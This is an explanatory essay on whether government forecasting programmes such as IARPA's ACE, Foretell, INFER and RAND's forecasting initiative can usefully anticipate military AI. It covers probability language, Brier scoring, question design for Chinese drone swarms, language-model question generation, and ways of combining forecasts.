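# Can government forecasting programmes usefully anticipate military AI?

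## What government forecasting programmes do, and what would make one useful

In a government forecasting programme, people or machines give numerical probabilities for stated events and are scored once the outcomes are known. An official might want to know, for example, whether a certain country will put an AI-controlled drone into service by the end of next year. The organisers put the question to dozens or thousands of forecasters, rather than asking one analyst for a written judgement, and combine the answers into one probability. American defence and intelligence agencies have tried versions of this since 2003, and Britain has had its own programme since 2020. Most of the questions have been about geopolitics in general. Military AI, meaning the AI systems that armed forces build, buy or use in weapons, targeting, planning, intelligence or cyber operations, is harder to forecast because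 it changes fast and governments hide part of it.

### Why critics wanted numbers

Intelligence reports usually express uncertainty in words. Under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), US intelligence analysts choose from seven terms, each tied to a range of probabilities. "Almost no chance" covers 1 to 5 per cent, "very unlikely" 5 to 20, "unlikely" 20 to 45, "roughly even chance" 45 to 55, "likely" 55 to 80, "very likely" 80 to 95 and "almost certain" 95 to 99.

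Complaints about such language are much older than these rules. Wark (1964) reported in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* that people broadly agreed on what "probable" meant but disagreed about much of the other vocabulary. Marchio (2014) reports in *If the Weatherman Can* that Pentagon and White House officials pressed the agencies throughout the early 1970s to quantify their doubts. In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency gave way and began printing percentages in some of its reports. It then surveyed 750 readers. Only 128 replied, but most of those liked the percentages and thought they made the judgements more credible. This is evidence that readers wanted percentages, but not that percentages improved their decisions.

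The modern ranges have also drawn criticism. In *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022) object that "likely" spans 25 percentage points, so an analyst uses the same word for an event barely more probable than not and for one four times as likely to happen as not. Most of the policy experts and former analysts they interviewed preferred percentages.

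The failed Bay of Pigs invasion is the standard example of how vague words can mislead. Early in 1961 President Kennedy's government was weighing a CIA plan to land about a thousand Cuban exiles and bring down Fidel Castro. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, reviewed the plan and wrote that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". According to the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman's *War and Chance* (2019), Brigadier General David Gray, who drafted the review, said fifteen years later that the chiefs had put the odds at about three in ten. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara remembered reading the phrase as a warning. The commandant of the Marine Corps thought the plan should have worked, and Kennedy came to believe that the chiefs had endorsed it.

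The phrase "fair chance" may not deserve all the blame. The figure of three in ten rests on one officer's memory, and the same memorandum gave a "favorable assessment" of the chances of initial military success, so a hopeful reader could have relied on other passages. But the phrase is ambiguous. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* reports that when the forecasting company Good Judgment asked workshop participants to put a number on "fair chance", their answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent, with a median of 60.

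Numerical forecasts can be hard to use when they conflict. In April 2011 Barack Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95 per cent. The agency's deputy director said about 60, and teams told to argue the sceptical side went as low as 30 or 40. Obama said he had got "not more certainty but more confusion". The estimates were clear, but he had no agreed way to combine them and no record of past accuracy by which to judge whether the 95 deserved more weight than the 60.

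Some practitioners conclude that such figures are worthless. James Mattis, later US defense secretary, wrote in 2008 that accurate prediction of the outcome of military action was "not scientifically possible". Friedman replies that anyone who fully accepts this can never argue that one policy is more likely to succeed than another. A milder objection is harder to dismiss. Perhaps people can judge such chances only roughly, and a precise figure implies knowledge that nobody has. Collecting many forecasts and scoring them is the way to test this.

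### How a programme asks and scores

The RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI), which the American research organisation RAND ran until 2026, worked in a typical way. RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) describes the steps. Researchers and the policymakers they supported named a broad topic. Staff broke it into smaller questions with definite answers, which is called issue decomposition, and wrote criteria for judging each answer. Forecasters then entered a probability between 0 and 100 per cent and a short reason, and revised their forecasts several times a month. Software combined the forecasts (aggregation), at first by taking the plain average, though RAND planned to give more weight later to people with better records. When the outcome became clear, an administrator settled the question by its written criteria. Forecasts could be scored only after this step, called resolution.

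A platform like this, on which people state probabilities directly, is a prediction poll. In a prediction market, people trade contracts. For example, a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not might sell for 30 cents, which implies a probability of roughly 30 per cent. A trader who thinks the real chance is 50 per cent will buy, which pushes the price up. Ciocca and colleagues recommend polls partly because traders make some of their money through good timing, so profit is an imperfect measure of judgement.

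Polls commonly use the Brier score, which for one question is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.7 therefore scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst possible. Someone who answers 50 per cent to every question always scores 0.25. The organisers average the scores over many questions because a single bad result may be bad luck.

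Because the score squares the error, forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is 70 per cent and says 0.7, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 0.9 to sound more decisive, she can expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. More generally, someone who believes p and states f expects p(1 − p) + (f − p)², which is smallest when f equals p. Not every scoring rule has this property. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, point out that if forecasters earned points equal to the probability they gave to the actual outcome, their best strategy would be to answer 0 or 100 per cent every time.

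Brier scores from different programmes are not always comparable. Some programmes add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score. A 0.7 forecast then scores 0.18 if the event happens and 0.98 if it doesn't, the scale runs from 0 to 2, and always forecasting 0.5 earns a score of 0.5. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Someone who gets only questions with near-certain answers will score well without much skill, so RFI ranked its forecasters by how they did relative to the crowd.

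Calibration, a narrower idea, is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Things that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance happen about nine times in ten. Very few officials come near this. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Friedman analysed more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from NATO countries and their partners. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance were true 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave 10 per cent were true 32 per cent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and most would have done better to answer 50 per cent every time. The officials showed some knowledge, since the statements they rated more probable were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled the benefit. Using words instead of numbers did not help. Among officials who answered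 in the intelligence agencies' vocabulary, statements rated "almost certain" were true only 68 per cent of the time.

Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. If it rains on a fifth of the days in a city, a forecaster who says "20 per cent" every morning has excellent calibration but does not help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell rainy days from dry ones.

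### The main programmes

Ciocca and colleagues list fourteen US programmes between 1994 and 2022, several of which relied on statistical models or automated reading of news and scientific papers. The table covers the main ones that used people's probability judgements, plus the British platform. IARPA is the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. DARPA is its older counterpart in the Pentagon.

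| Programme | Dates | Who ran or funded it | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Analysis Market | 2003 | DARPA | Market in geopolitical events, closed within the year after a row over betting on national security |
| Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM) | 2010–2020 | IARPA | Market on a classified network for staff and contractors with top-secret clearance |
| Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) | 2010–2015 | IARPA | Tournament between research teams, won by the Good Judgment Project |
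| Forecasting Science and Technology (ForeST), with its SciCast platform | 2013–2015 | IARPA, George Mason University | Crowd forecasts of developments in science and technology |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 2016–2020 | IARPA | Contest between systems that joined human forecasters with software |
| Cosmic Bazaar | From 2020 | British government | Prediction poll for officials across departments and from some allies |
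| Foretell | Until January 2022 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | Public poll on technology and security policy |
| INFER | From 2022 | University of Maryland laboratory, with the firm Cultivate Labs | Successor to Foretell, with separate platforms planned for people inside and outside government |
| RFI | Running by 2024, closed by August 2026 | RAND | Successor to INFER |

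Foretell, INFER and RFI are one programme that changed hands twice. It is the most relevant to military AI because technology was its main subject from the start. CSET, the Georgetown centre, built Foretell to connect forecasts of near-term events with the larger questions that policymakers care about. INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) promised the US government "early warning" on critical technology trends. When RFI closed, its record held 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people on 409 questions, 298 of which RAND had scored. Cosmic Bazaar had more people from inside government, with 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries in its first year. ACE also introduced the term "superforecaster" for someone selected for a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

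### Four kinds of military AI development

A question about progress in military AI can refer to different kinds of event. Software that flies a fighter aircraft, for example, shows a capability if it beats a trained human pilot in a trial. It is fielded when an air force puts it into operational squadrons, and used in combat when it flies against a real enemy. If a defence ministry rewrites its rules on when a human must approve a shot, that is a change of policy, and if a parliament pays for a hundred more aircraft, that is a change of budget.

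These events leave different kinds of public evidence. Developers often have reason to publicise a successful trial, since it attracts money and may impress rivals, but they choose which trials to disclose. Fielding tends to be harder to confirm, because a contract may be public while the number of working units stays secret. In combat, outsiders can often establish that a drone hit something, but have trouble telling whether software or a person chose the target. Budgets and directives are usually the easiest to check, at least in countries that publish them.

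The steps from funding a weapon to using it in combat do not always come in the same order. A government can write rules for weapons nobody has built, and an army under pressure may send a prototype to the front before any formal decision to adopt it. So a good record of forecasting defence budgets is weak evidence that the same forecasters can predict use in combat, and an impressive demonstration does not show when soldiers will have the system.

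### Three tests of usefulness

A forecast is useful to an official only if it improves on what the official would otherwise have had, arrives with enough lead time, and could change a decision. ODNI already sets similar standards for written analysis, which must be accurate, timely and relevant to its readers.

Whether a forecasting programme improves accuracy depends on what it is compared with. The officials Friedman surveyed are easy to beat, but they were answering quickly, mostly about present facts, and he calls the results a measure of intuition. Trained analysts writing considered reports may do much better. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts who, if anything, were not confident enough. A short briefing is also a cheap alternative to a programme. Officials who spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence averaged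 a Brier score of 0.274, against 0.291 for those who did not. Even the briefed officials did worse than if they had answered 50 per cent throughout. A programme should therefore have to beat a competent written report, or at least officials who have had this sort of briefing, before anyone credits it with an improvement.

Lead time is the time between a forecast and the event, during which someone could act. How much is needed depends on the action. A diplomat preparing for a vote may need a week, while an army that wants a new defence against autonomous drones may need years to design, buy and install it. Forecasts generally get better as the event approaches, so a programme can report an excellent average score that comes largely from forecasts made in the final days, when it was too late to act.

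The last test depends on the decision as much as on the forecast. *How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future* (Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a national security adviser who learns that the risk of war with China has risen from 10 to 20 per cent, and who might then move forces or open diplomatic channels. A rough calculation can show whether a shift of that size matters. Suppose that protecting an airbase against drone swarms costs $20 million and would prevent $100 million of damage if an attack came. On those figures alone, the protection is worth buying once the chance of an attack passes 20 per cent. A rise from 10 to 30 per cent should therefore change the decision, but a larger rise from 40 to 80 per cent should not, because the protection was already worth buying at 40 per cent.

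## Writing questions about military AI that can be answered

An official deciding whether to buy that protection may start from a broader question, such as "Who is ahead in military AI?" Forecasts on that question can't be scored, because it has no date and people do not agree on how to measure being ahead. One analyst might count research papers, another drones in service, and a third might look at how well the drones work when an enemy jams their radio links, so in 2030 they could look at the same facts and name different leaders.

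The RAND Forecasting Initiative's website used the question of which countries would take the lead in AI research, microelectronics, software development and skilled people as a topic heading. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, call the gap between what people can measure and what they want to know the "problem of measurement". Issue decomposition is an attempt to narrow that gap.

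### How Foretell broke up a big question

When CSET launched Foretell in 2020, it asked what technology and security would look like in 2025. Its staff chose two uncertainties, tension between the United States and China and the fortunes of the AI industry, and supposed that each could rise or fall. This gave four possible worlds, but they dropped the one in which both fell because they thought it unlikely. In "Domestic & Securitized", tensions rise while the economy weakens and AI companies come to rely on defence money. In "Virtually Integrated", tensions ease, AI booms and companies hire remote staff around the world. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", tensions and the industry both grow, and the Pentagon and the AI companies fall out.

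The staff then listed drivers for each scenario, meaning changes that people should see in the near term if the world were heading towards it. They looked for measurable indicators of each driver. For tension between the United States and China, they chose trade, visas for Chinese citizens, American opinion of China and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. Some drivers had no indicator. Aiken and Page (2020), *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today*, has a request for suggestions in place of an indicator for "increasing public interest in automation".

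Forecasters saw the past values of each indicator and predicted the next ones, while software separately extended the past trend. CSET measured the difference between the two, which it called the trend departure, as a multiple of the trend's 95 per cent confidence interval so that it could compare indicators. Trade between the two countries in 2019 was $560 billion, $109 billion below the trend. The interval was $71 billion, so the departure was 109/71, or 1.5. For 2021 the crowd expected trade to be $142 billion below the trend, but the interval had widened to $156 billion, so the departure was only 0.9.

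The last step was to recombine the results. The four indicators of tension had departures of 0.9, 1.1, 0.5 and 0, which average about 0.6. The average rises to 0.8 if trade gets half the weight and airspace incursions a tenth. The crowd also expected Pentagon spending on AI research to run slightly above trend. Page and colleagues concluded that the two high-tension scenarios were the most likely, but did not determine which of the two was more likely.

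They chose not to calculate a total for each scenario, because the choice of indicators and weights would have magnified any errors. Their table supports this reasoning. Adding up the departures for each scenario, with a change counted as positive when it fits the scenario and negative when it contradicts it, gives 4.3 for Virtually Integrated, 1.0 for Tense Economic-Security Balance and −4.3 for Domestic & Securitized. These totals contradict their published conclusion. Almost all of the difference comes from advertisements for remote software jobs, which had a departure of 5.2 in the first year of the pandemic.

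CSET's *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results* reports that the crowd's forecasts were more accurate than the trend lines, although some forecasters may have seen part of the data before they answered. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes the programme's later and simpler scheme, in which staff divide an issue into drivers, sub-drivers and "signals" to ask about, then combine the forecasts in a dashboard, a report or an index.

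### Using a crowd to settle an argument between experts

In its fullest trial, CSET asked what would happen to the relationship between the US Department of Defense and Silicon Valley, a question on which experts disagreed. The Pentagon wanted commercial AI and the people who build it, but in 2018 Google employees had protested against their company's work for the Pentagon. Page (2021) consulted 17 people from government, industry and universities for *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement*. Ten expected the relationship to improve over five years, five expected no change and two expected it to get worse.

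In interviews, Page asked what a better or worse relationship would look like and what might cause it. He drew six factors from the answers, plus two measures of the relationship itself: contracts and the Pentagon's access to skilled people. He turned these into 19 indicators. The experts said how a rise in each factor would affect the relationship and forecast every indicator. Foretell's crowd then forecast the same indicators, and by November 2021, 382 people had made more than 2,700 forecasts. The table gives one indicator for each factor and one for contracts.

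| Factor or measure | Experts' view of an increase | Indicator | Experts expecting improvement | Other experts | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese military aggression | 82% said it would improve the relationship | Chance that China seizes a Taiwanese-held feature in the South China Sea within six months | 13% | 21% | 8% |
| Chinese technology | 71% improve | Ratio of Chinese to American papers among the top 1% in AI, 2023 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
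| Strength of US technology companies | 24% improve, 29% worsen | Yearly revenue of five large companies, 2024 | $2.6 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| US political polarisation | 65% worsen | Polarisation score, 2024 | 51 | 52 | 55 |
| Distrust of the military and government | 65% worsen | Americans with low confidence in the military, 2024 | 28% | 31% | 31% |
| Silicon Valley protests | 76% worsen | Chance of an employee protest over Pentagon work within a year | 38% | 56% | 25% |
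| Contracts | Sign of a better relationship | Yearly Pentagon contracts with the same five companies, 2024 | $1.9 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |

The differences between the two groups of experts were statistically significant on three indicators, namely confidence in the military, company revenue and the value of contracts. On all three, the crowd sided with the less hopeful group. But it was more hopeful than the experts on some other indicators. It expected fewer protests, and it expected the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, to move 19.6 projects into military use in 2023, against the experts' 14.8. The crowd and the experts agreed on several others, such as the chance of a Chinese attack on Vietnam, India or Taiwan within six months (9 per cent).

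Page concluded that the method can separate disagreements about what will happen, which a crowd can help with, from disagreements about what an event would mean. Everyone who thought a stronger technology sector would help the relationship belonged to the hopeful group, and no forecast of company revenue could show whether they were right. Page also recommended that experts reconsider forecasts far from everyone else's and keep a record so that surprises stand out. Soon after the survey, new data showed that investment in private technology companies had risen 25 per cent in a quarter, well above what any of the experts had expected.

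Page called the study a proof of concept, which is fair. With 19 indicators and a 5 per cent threshold, about one difference would look significant by chance alone, and 17 people is a small sample. The crowd's agreement with one group didn't show that the group was right, because most of the outcomes were still years away. Several experts named causes that Page could not easily measure, including AI regulation and the culture of the Pentagon. He suggested pairing the method with scenario planning and adding conditional forecasts, in which people estimate what will happen with and without a given government policy.

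### A worked example: Chinese drone swarms

The same approach can turn "Will China field autonomous drone swarms?" into questions that can be answered. A question writer first needs to know what has already happened. In March 2026 Chinese state television broadcast a full demonstration of Atlas, a system that launches a swarm from a vehicle. CETC, a state-owned electronics company that makes military equipment, says that Chinese swarms of identical drones are mature, but that combining aircraft with vehicles on land and at sea remains difficult (Liang 2026, *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*).

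Loose wording would make some questions too easy. Liang (2026) reports in *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* that a new version of the Hongshan control system can already connect drones, ground vehicles and boats. If a question asked only whether a Chinese company would "unveil" a mixed swarm, the answer might already be yes before forecasting began.

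Five questions could cover the issue, assuming forecasting opens in January 2027. In these questions, "swarm" means at least 20 uncrewed aircraft that fly together and divide tasks among themselves without a person steering each one, and "PLA" means the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces.

| What it tracks | Question | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Will Chinese state media or a manufacturer publish footage, between 1 January and 31 December 2027, of a live exercise in which a swarm works with uncrewed ground vehicles or boats? | The footage, with a written statement of how many machines took part. Animations and displays on a stand do not count. |
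| Fielding, by China's account | Will the PLA's newspaper or state television identify, by 31 December 2028, a particular PLA unit that trains with a vehicle-launched swarm? | The report must name or number the unit. Manufacturers' crews and test units do not count. |
| Fielding, by an outside account | Will an edition of the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on China's armed forces, published in 2027 or 2028, describe PLA drone swarms as in operational service? | The public text. "Developing" or "testing" means no. If no edition appears, the administrator cancels the question. |
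| Activity near China | Will the defence ministry of Japan or Taiwan report, by 31 December 2028, at least 20 Chinese military drones flying as one group? | The ministry's own statement. Separate flights on one day do not count. |
| Autonomy | Will at least four of five specialists judge in January 2029 that a PLA unit probably has a swarm that can choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack? | The organisers name the specialists before forecasting opens. Each votes separately on public evidence and gives reasons. |

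China controls the evidence for the first two questions but not for the next two. The panel in the last row decides what no single document is likely to settle. The organisers could add an indicator from civilian industry, since the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) recommends using data from China's civilian drone makers and research institutes as evidence about its military technology.

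### Where such questions go wrong

The word "autonomous" is ambiguous because people use it both for what a weapon can do and for what it did. Sari (2026) quotes the chair of a United Nations expert group, whose definition covers a weapon that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by its human operator. Under that definition, a drone counts even if its crew always switches the feature off. One of the 19 indicators in Page's study, whether the US military would acknowledge using an autonomous drone to kill someone within a year, had a stricter test. The drone had to meet the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon and also to have operated autonomously during the attack (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone*, 2021).

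That wording was clear, but the evidence was still hard to get. The same page mentions the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made attack drone that the United Nations had linked to an autonomous attack in Libya. Outsiders could not tell whether a person had been controlling it. Careful wording cannot solve this problem, so question writers have to ask in advance who would know the answer and whether they would disclose it.

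The drone question also depended on official admission, because only a statement by someone with authority could settle it. The crowd's forecast was 17 per cent, but a government can keep quiet about an attack, so the chance of an attack could have been much higher. Page wanted the indicator as a sign of public distrust, and an acknowledged attack was reasonable to ask about for that purpose. An air-defence planner would need the chance of the attack itself. An administrator later cancelled the question.

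A made-up example for the second swarm question shows how much secrecy matters. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the PLA will have an operational swarm unit by the end of 2028. If it has one, there is a 50 per cent chance that state media will identify it. If it doesn't, there is a 5 per cent chance that they will wrongly seem to do so. The correct forecast for the question is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.23. An official who took that 23 per cent as the chance of fielding would put it 17 points too low. If no report appears, the chance that the unit exists falls only from 40 to 26 per cent (0.20/0.77). A report would raise it to 87 per cent (0.20/0.23). Organisers should therefore ask specialists for such estimates and publish them beside the forecast.

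A proxy can also stop measuring what forecasters care about. CSET dropped one of its study's 20 original indicators, which was based on an index of geopolitical risk, because the index's method changed substantially after the question had opened. Even a proxy whose definition stays the same can be misleading. The number of drones in the air is easy to count, but CETC itself warns that hundreds of drones flying together are not necessarily effective in combat. CETC would judge a swarm by how well it survives, senses, plans, carries out its mission and learns. The Zhuhai airshow has a similar weakness as a source. Zhao (2026), in *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show*, calls it the only regular event where the public can look closely at Chinese military hardware, but adds that this applies particularly to export models, which may differ from what the PLA uses.

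### Precise questions against relevant ones

Every fix for these faults makes a question narrower, and critics say the programmes' questions are already too narrow. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* argues that IARPA's tournaments chose questions that were easy to write and settle "at the expense of policy relevance". That choice suited the tournaments, which were meant to measure accuracy and needed many clear outcomes quickly, but an official can reasonably ask what a good score on such questions is worth. Even people who run forecasting platforms accept part of the criticism. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, 2026), a joint method from RAND and the public forecasting platform Metaculus, describes narrow questions as "not that useful in isolation".

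One response is to ask questions in clusters, as Foretell did. Tetlock, whose team won IARPA's ACE tournament, proposed sets of short-term questions that could together shift a debate, even if no single question could settle it. A cluster makes the reasoning visible, so critics can challenge a particular step. But someone still has to decide which questions to include and how much weight to give each answer, and scoring the individual forecasts does not test those decisions. The remote-jobs figure in Foretell's table illustrates the risk of combining answers with a careless formula.

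Another reply is to involve the people who will use the forecasts. The Federation of American Scientists wants officials from bodies such as the National Security Council and the Pentagon to help write the questions. INFER had already tried something similar. Its *Looking back* (2023) describes workshops with experts from inside and outside US intelligence and defence on Iran's nuclear capabilities and influence over armed groups. INFER reported this as an achievement but gave no evidence that the forecasts changed a decision. Agachi and colleagues add a filter called value of information, which ranks questions by how much the answer would matter, so a question can be dropped if an official would do the same thing whatever the answer. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, would fit question design into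 techniques that intelligence analysts already use, such as scenario planning and red-team analysis, in which a group argues the opponent's side.

A panel of judges lets a programme ask about things that no published number measures, such as whether a swarm is really autonomous. But forecasters must then predict the panel's opinion, which may differ from the truth. The panel may also share the forecasters' blind spots, especially if everyone relies on the same public sources. Some safeguards are easy to adopt. Judges should not see the crowd's forecast before they vote, and they should be able to answer "cannot tell", in which case the administrator cancels the question. If they often give that answer, officials learn that public evidence cannot support the forecast they wanted.

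### Letting language models write the questions

Clusters need many questions, and careful wording takes time. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the company FutureSearch that uses language models to do much of this work. Starting from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, AI agents searched the web, proposed 14,073 rough questions and then added precise criteria. Other agents checked whether each question was good, whether it was ambiguous and whether an AI could resolve it later. Removing weak questions and duplicates left 1,499, about one in nine.

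The agents settled the questions several months later, and a human expert checked a random 100. Three should have been cancelled, and Bosse and colleagues estimated a cancellation rate of about 4 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent historically on Metaculus, where people write the questions. The plausible range for their estimate is 1.1 to 8.4 per cent, so it is uncertain whether the system does better than human writers. The agents settled four of the 100 wrongly, including two that they should have cancelled. In a separate review, expert forecasters accepted 112 of 149 questions, called 25 trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

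These are good results for ordinary news questions that close within three months, but they are weaker evidence about military AI. Bosse and colleagues note that starting from news favours current affairs over science and technology, and they treated relevance to decisions as a secondary goal. The agents had most difficulty with databases that they had to search interactively, and with showing that something had *not* happened when the press would not have covered it. The second problem is common with secret weapons programmes. The filter also kept only questions that an agent rated "very certainly" possible to settle, so it would probably discard many of the questions a defence official most wants to ask.

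The models could still draft the clusters. In another test, Bosse and colleagues had an AI forecaster research and answer three to five smaller questions before it answered each of 500 of their main questions. Its average Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and it did better in 94 per cent of random resamples of the data. The main questions were already precise, so the gain does not show that a model can break up a vague question such as "Who is ahead in military AI?" in a way that officials would accept. It would be sensible for models to propose dozens of indicators and check their wording and sources, and for officials and specialists to choose which ones matter.

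## Choosing forecasters and combining their estimates

A programme needs people to answer its questions and a way to combine hundreds of answers into one probability. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from ACE, IARPA's forecasting tournament.

### How IARPA set up the tournament

IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* describes a programme to find better ways to collect, weight and combine "the judgments of many intelligence analysts". In practice, most of the forecasters were volunteers from the public. Five teams from universities and industry recruited thousands of them, and each team tested its own methods.

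According to *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, the volunteers answered about 100 questions a year on political, economic and social events. Every day each team sent its combined forecasts to an independent evaluator, who scored them against what happened. The teams were compared with a control group, whose forecast was the plain average of its members' answers. IARPA aimed to beat this group, which represented the best existing forecasts, by more than 50 per cent.

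Most of IARPA's questions looked more than a month but less than a year ahead (Kokotajlo 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). IARPA chose them so that a reasonable forecast would fall between 10 and 90 per cent, which kept out questions with obvious answers. One was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013.

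This was a good design for comparing methods. The teams answered the same questions, so none could raise its score by picking easy ones, and the control group showed how much a team gained over simply averaging a crowd's forecasts. But intelligence agencies don't normally forecast by averaging volunteers' estimates, so a team could beat the control group by a wide margin without forecasting better than the agencies.

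### Training, teams and track records

The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won easily. After two years it had improved on the control group by more than the other four teams combined. It also kept its volunteers, which most of its rivals struggled to do because forecasting took about an hour a week.

The volunteers were unrepresentative of the public. Kokotajlo reports that 83 per cent were men, 74 per cent were US citizens and 57 per cent had postgraduate training. They received a couple of hundred dollars a year in gift cards, yet many spent dozens of hours a week on the questions.

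The project gave some of them, chosen at random, about an hour of training. It covered common biases, averaging, and comparison classes, which means starting from how often similar things have happened before. For example, someone asked whether a new drone will enter service on time would first look up how many earlier drones did. The training improved accuracy by about 10 per cent, and it helped in all four years. Trained people also made more forecasts on each question, so some of the gain may have come from extra effort. When forecasters labelled which parts of the training they had used, only comparison classes had a significant positive correlation with accuracy.

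Some volunteers worked in teams and shared their reasoning, and on average these teams were 23 per cent more accurate than individuals. Each year the project also put its most accurate 2 per cent, the superforecasters, in teams together for the next year. About 70 per cent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, whereas most would have lost it if they had only been lucky. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65.

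Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than other forecasters looking 100 days ahead. This may be the tournament's most useful result for officials who need lead time. The best forecasters also tended to score higher on tests of intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness, and they updated their forecasts more often. Tetlock has written that commitment to updating and self-improvement predicts success about three times as strongly as intelligence does, but Kokotajlo could not find the data behind this.

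The tournament also helps answer the objection that a precise percentage implies knowledge nobody has, because the superforecasters' answers became less accurate when researchers rounded them. Kokotajlo first wrote that the researchers rounded to the nearest 5 percentage points, then added a correction that it may have been the nearest 10.

### Weighting and sharpening the average

The project gave some people's forecasts more weight than others. Suppose three people put the chance of an event at 90, 60 and 60 per cent. The plain average is 70. If the first person has a much better record and gets half the weight, the average rises to 75.

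The project then pushed the result away from 50 per cent, which forecasters call extremizing. A common formula for this replaces the average p with

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where a is a number the organisers choose. If a is 1, nothing changes. If a is 2, an average of 0.80 becomes 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94, and an average of 0.30 becomes 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) = 0.16. An average of 0.50 stays where it is. The government case study gives the example of an average of 70 per cent that might rise to 90, which would need an a of about 2.6.

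A combined forecast can reasonably be more confident than the individual forecasts because each forecaster may know something the others do not. Suppose a ceasefire starts out as likely as not. One analyst has good information from one side, another has good information from the other side, and each puts the chance at 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. If the two pieces of information are independent, someone who had both would multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. The formula gives the same answer with a = 2. But if both analysts had relied on the same newspaper article, the right answer would still be 80 per cent.

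So whether extremizing helps depends on how much information the forecasters share. Suppose the organisers turn 0.80 into 0.94. If such events really happen 94 per cent of the time, the expected Brier score improves from 0.076 to 0.056. If they happen 80 per cent of the time, it gets worse, from 0.16 to 0.18. Organisers usually choose the value of a that would have worked best on past questions, so the choice is reliable only to the extent that the new questions resemble the past ones.

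### Letting a market combine the estimates

In a small prediction market, someone who wants to buy may find that nobody wants to sell. Organisers can solve this with an automated market maker, software that will always trade and that changes its price after each trade. The US intelligence agencies' classified market (the ICPM) and the Good Judgment Project's market both used a version called the logarithmic market scoring rule, according to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and the research consultancy Arb.

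The software keeps track of how many "yes" shares (y) and "no" shares (n) it has sold. Each share pays 1 point if it turns out to be right. The total that traders have paid depends on

C = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

and the cost of any trade is the amount by which it raises C. The price of a "yes" share, which is also the market's probability, is e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)). The organisers choose b, which controls how far each trade moves the price.

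Suppose b is 100 and nobody has traded yet, so the price is 0.50. A trader buys 50 "yes" shares. C rises from 100 × ln(2) = 69.3 to 100 × ln(e^0.5 + 1) = 97.4, so she pays about 28 points, and the price moves to 1.65 / 2.65 = 0.62. If the event happens, she receives 50 points, a profit of 22; otherwise she loses the 28 she paid. She maximises her expected profit by buying until the price equals her own probability for the event, because until then each extra share costs less than she thinks it is worth.

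The choice of b matters a lot when there are few traders. If b were 10, the same purchase would move the price from 0.50 to 0.99, so one enthusiast could set the forecast. If b were 1,000, the price would move only to 0.51, and a handful of well-informed people would need to spend many points before it reflected what they knew. The organisers also bear the software's losses, which can reach b × ln(2) points, or 69 when b is 100.

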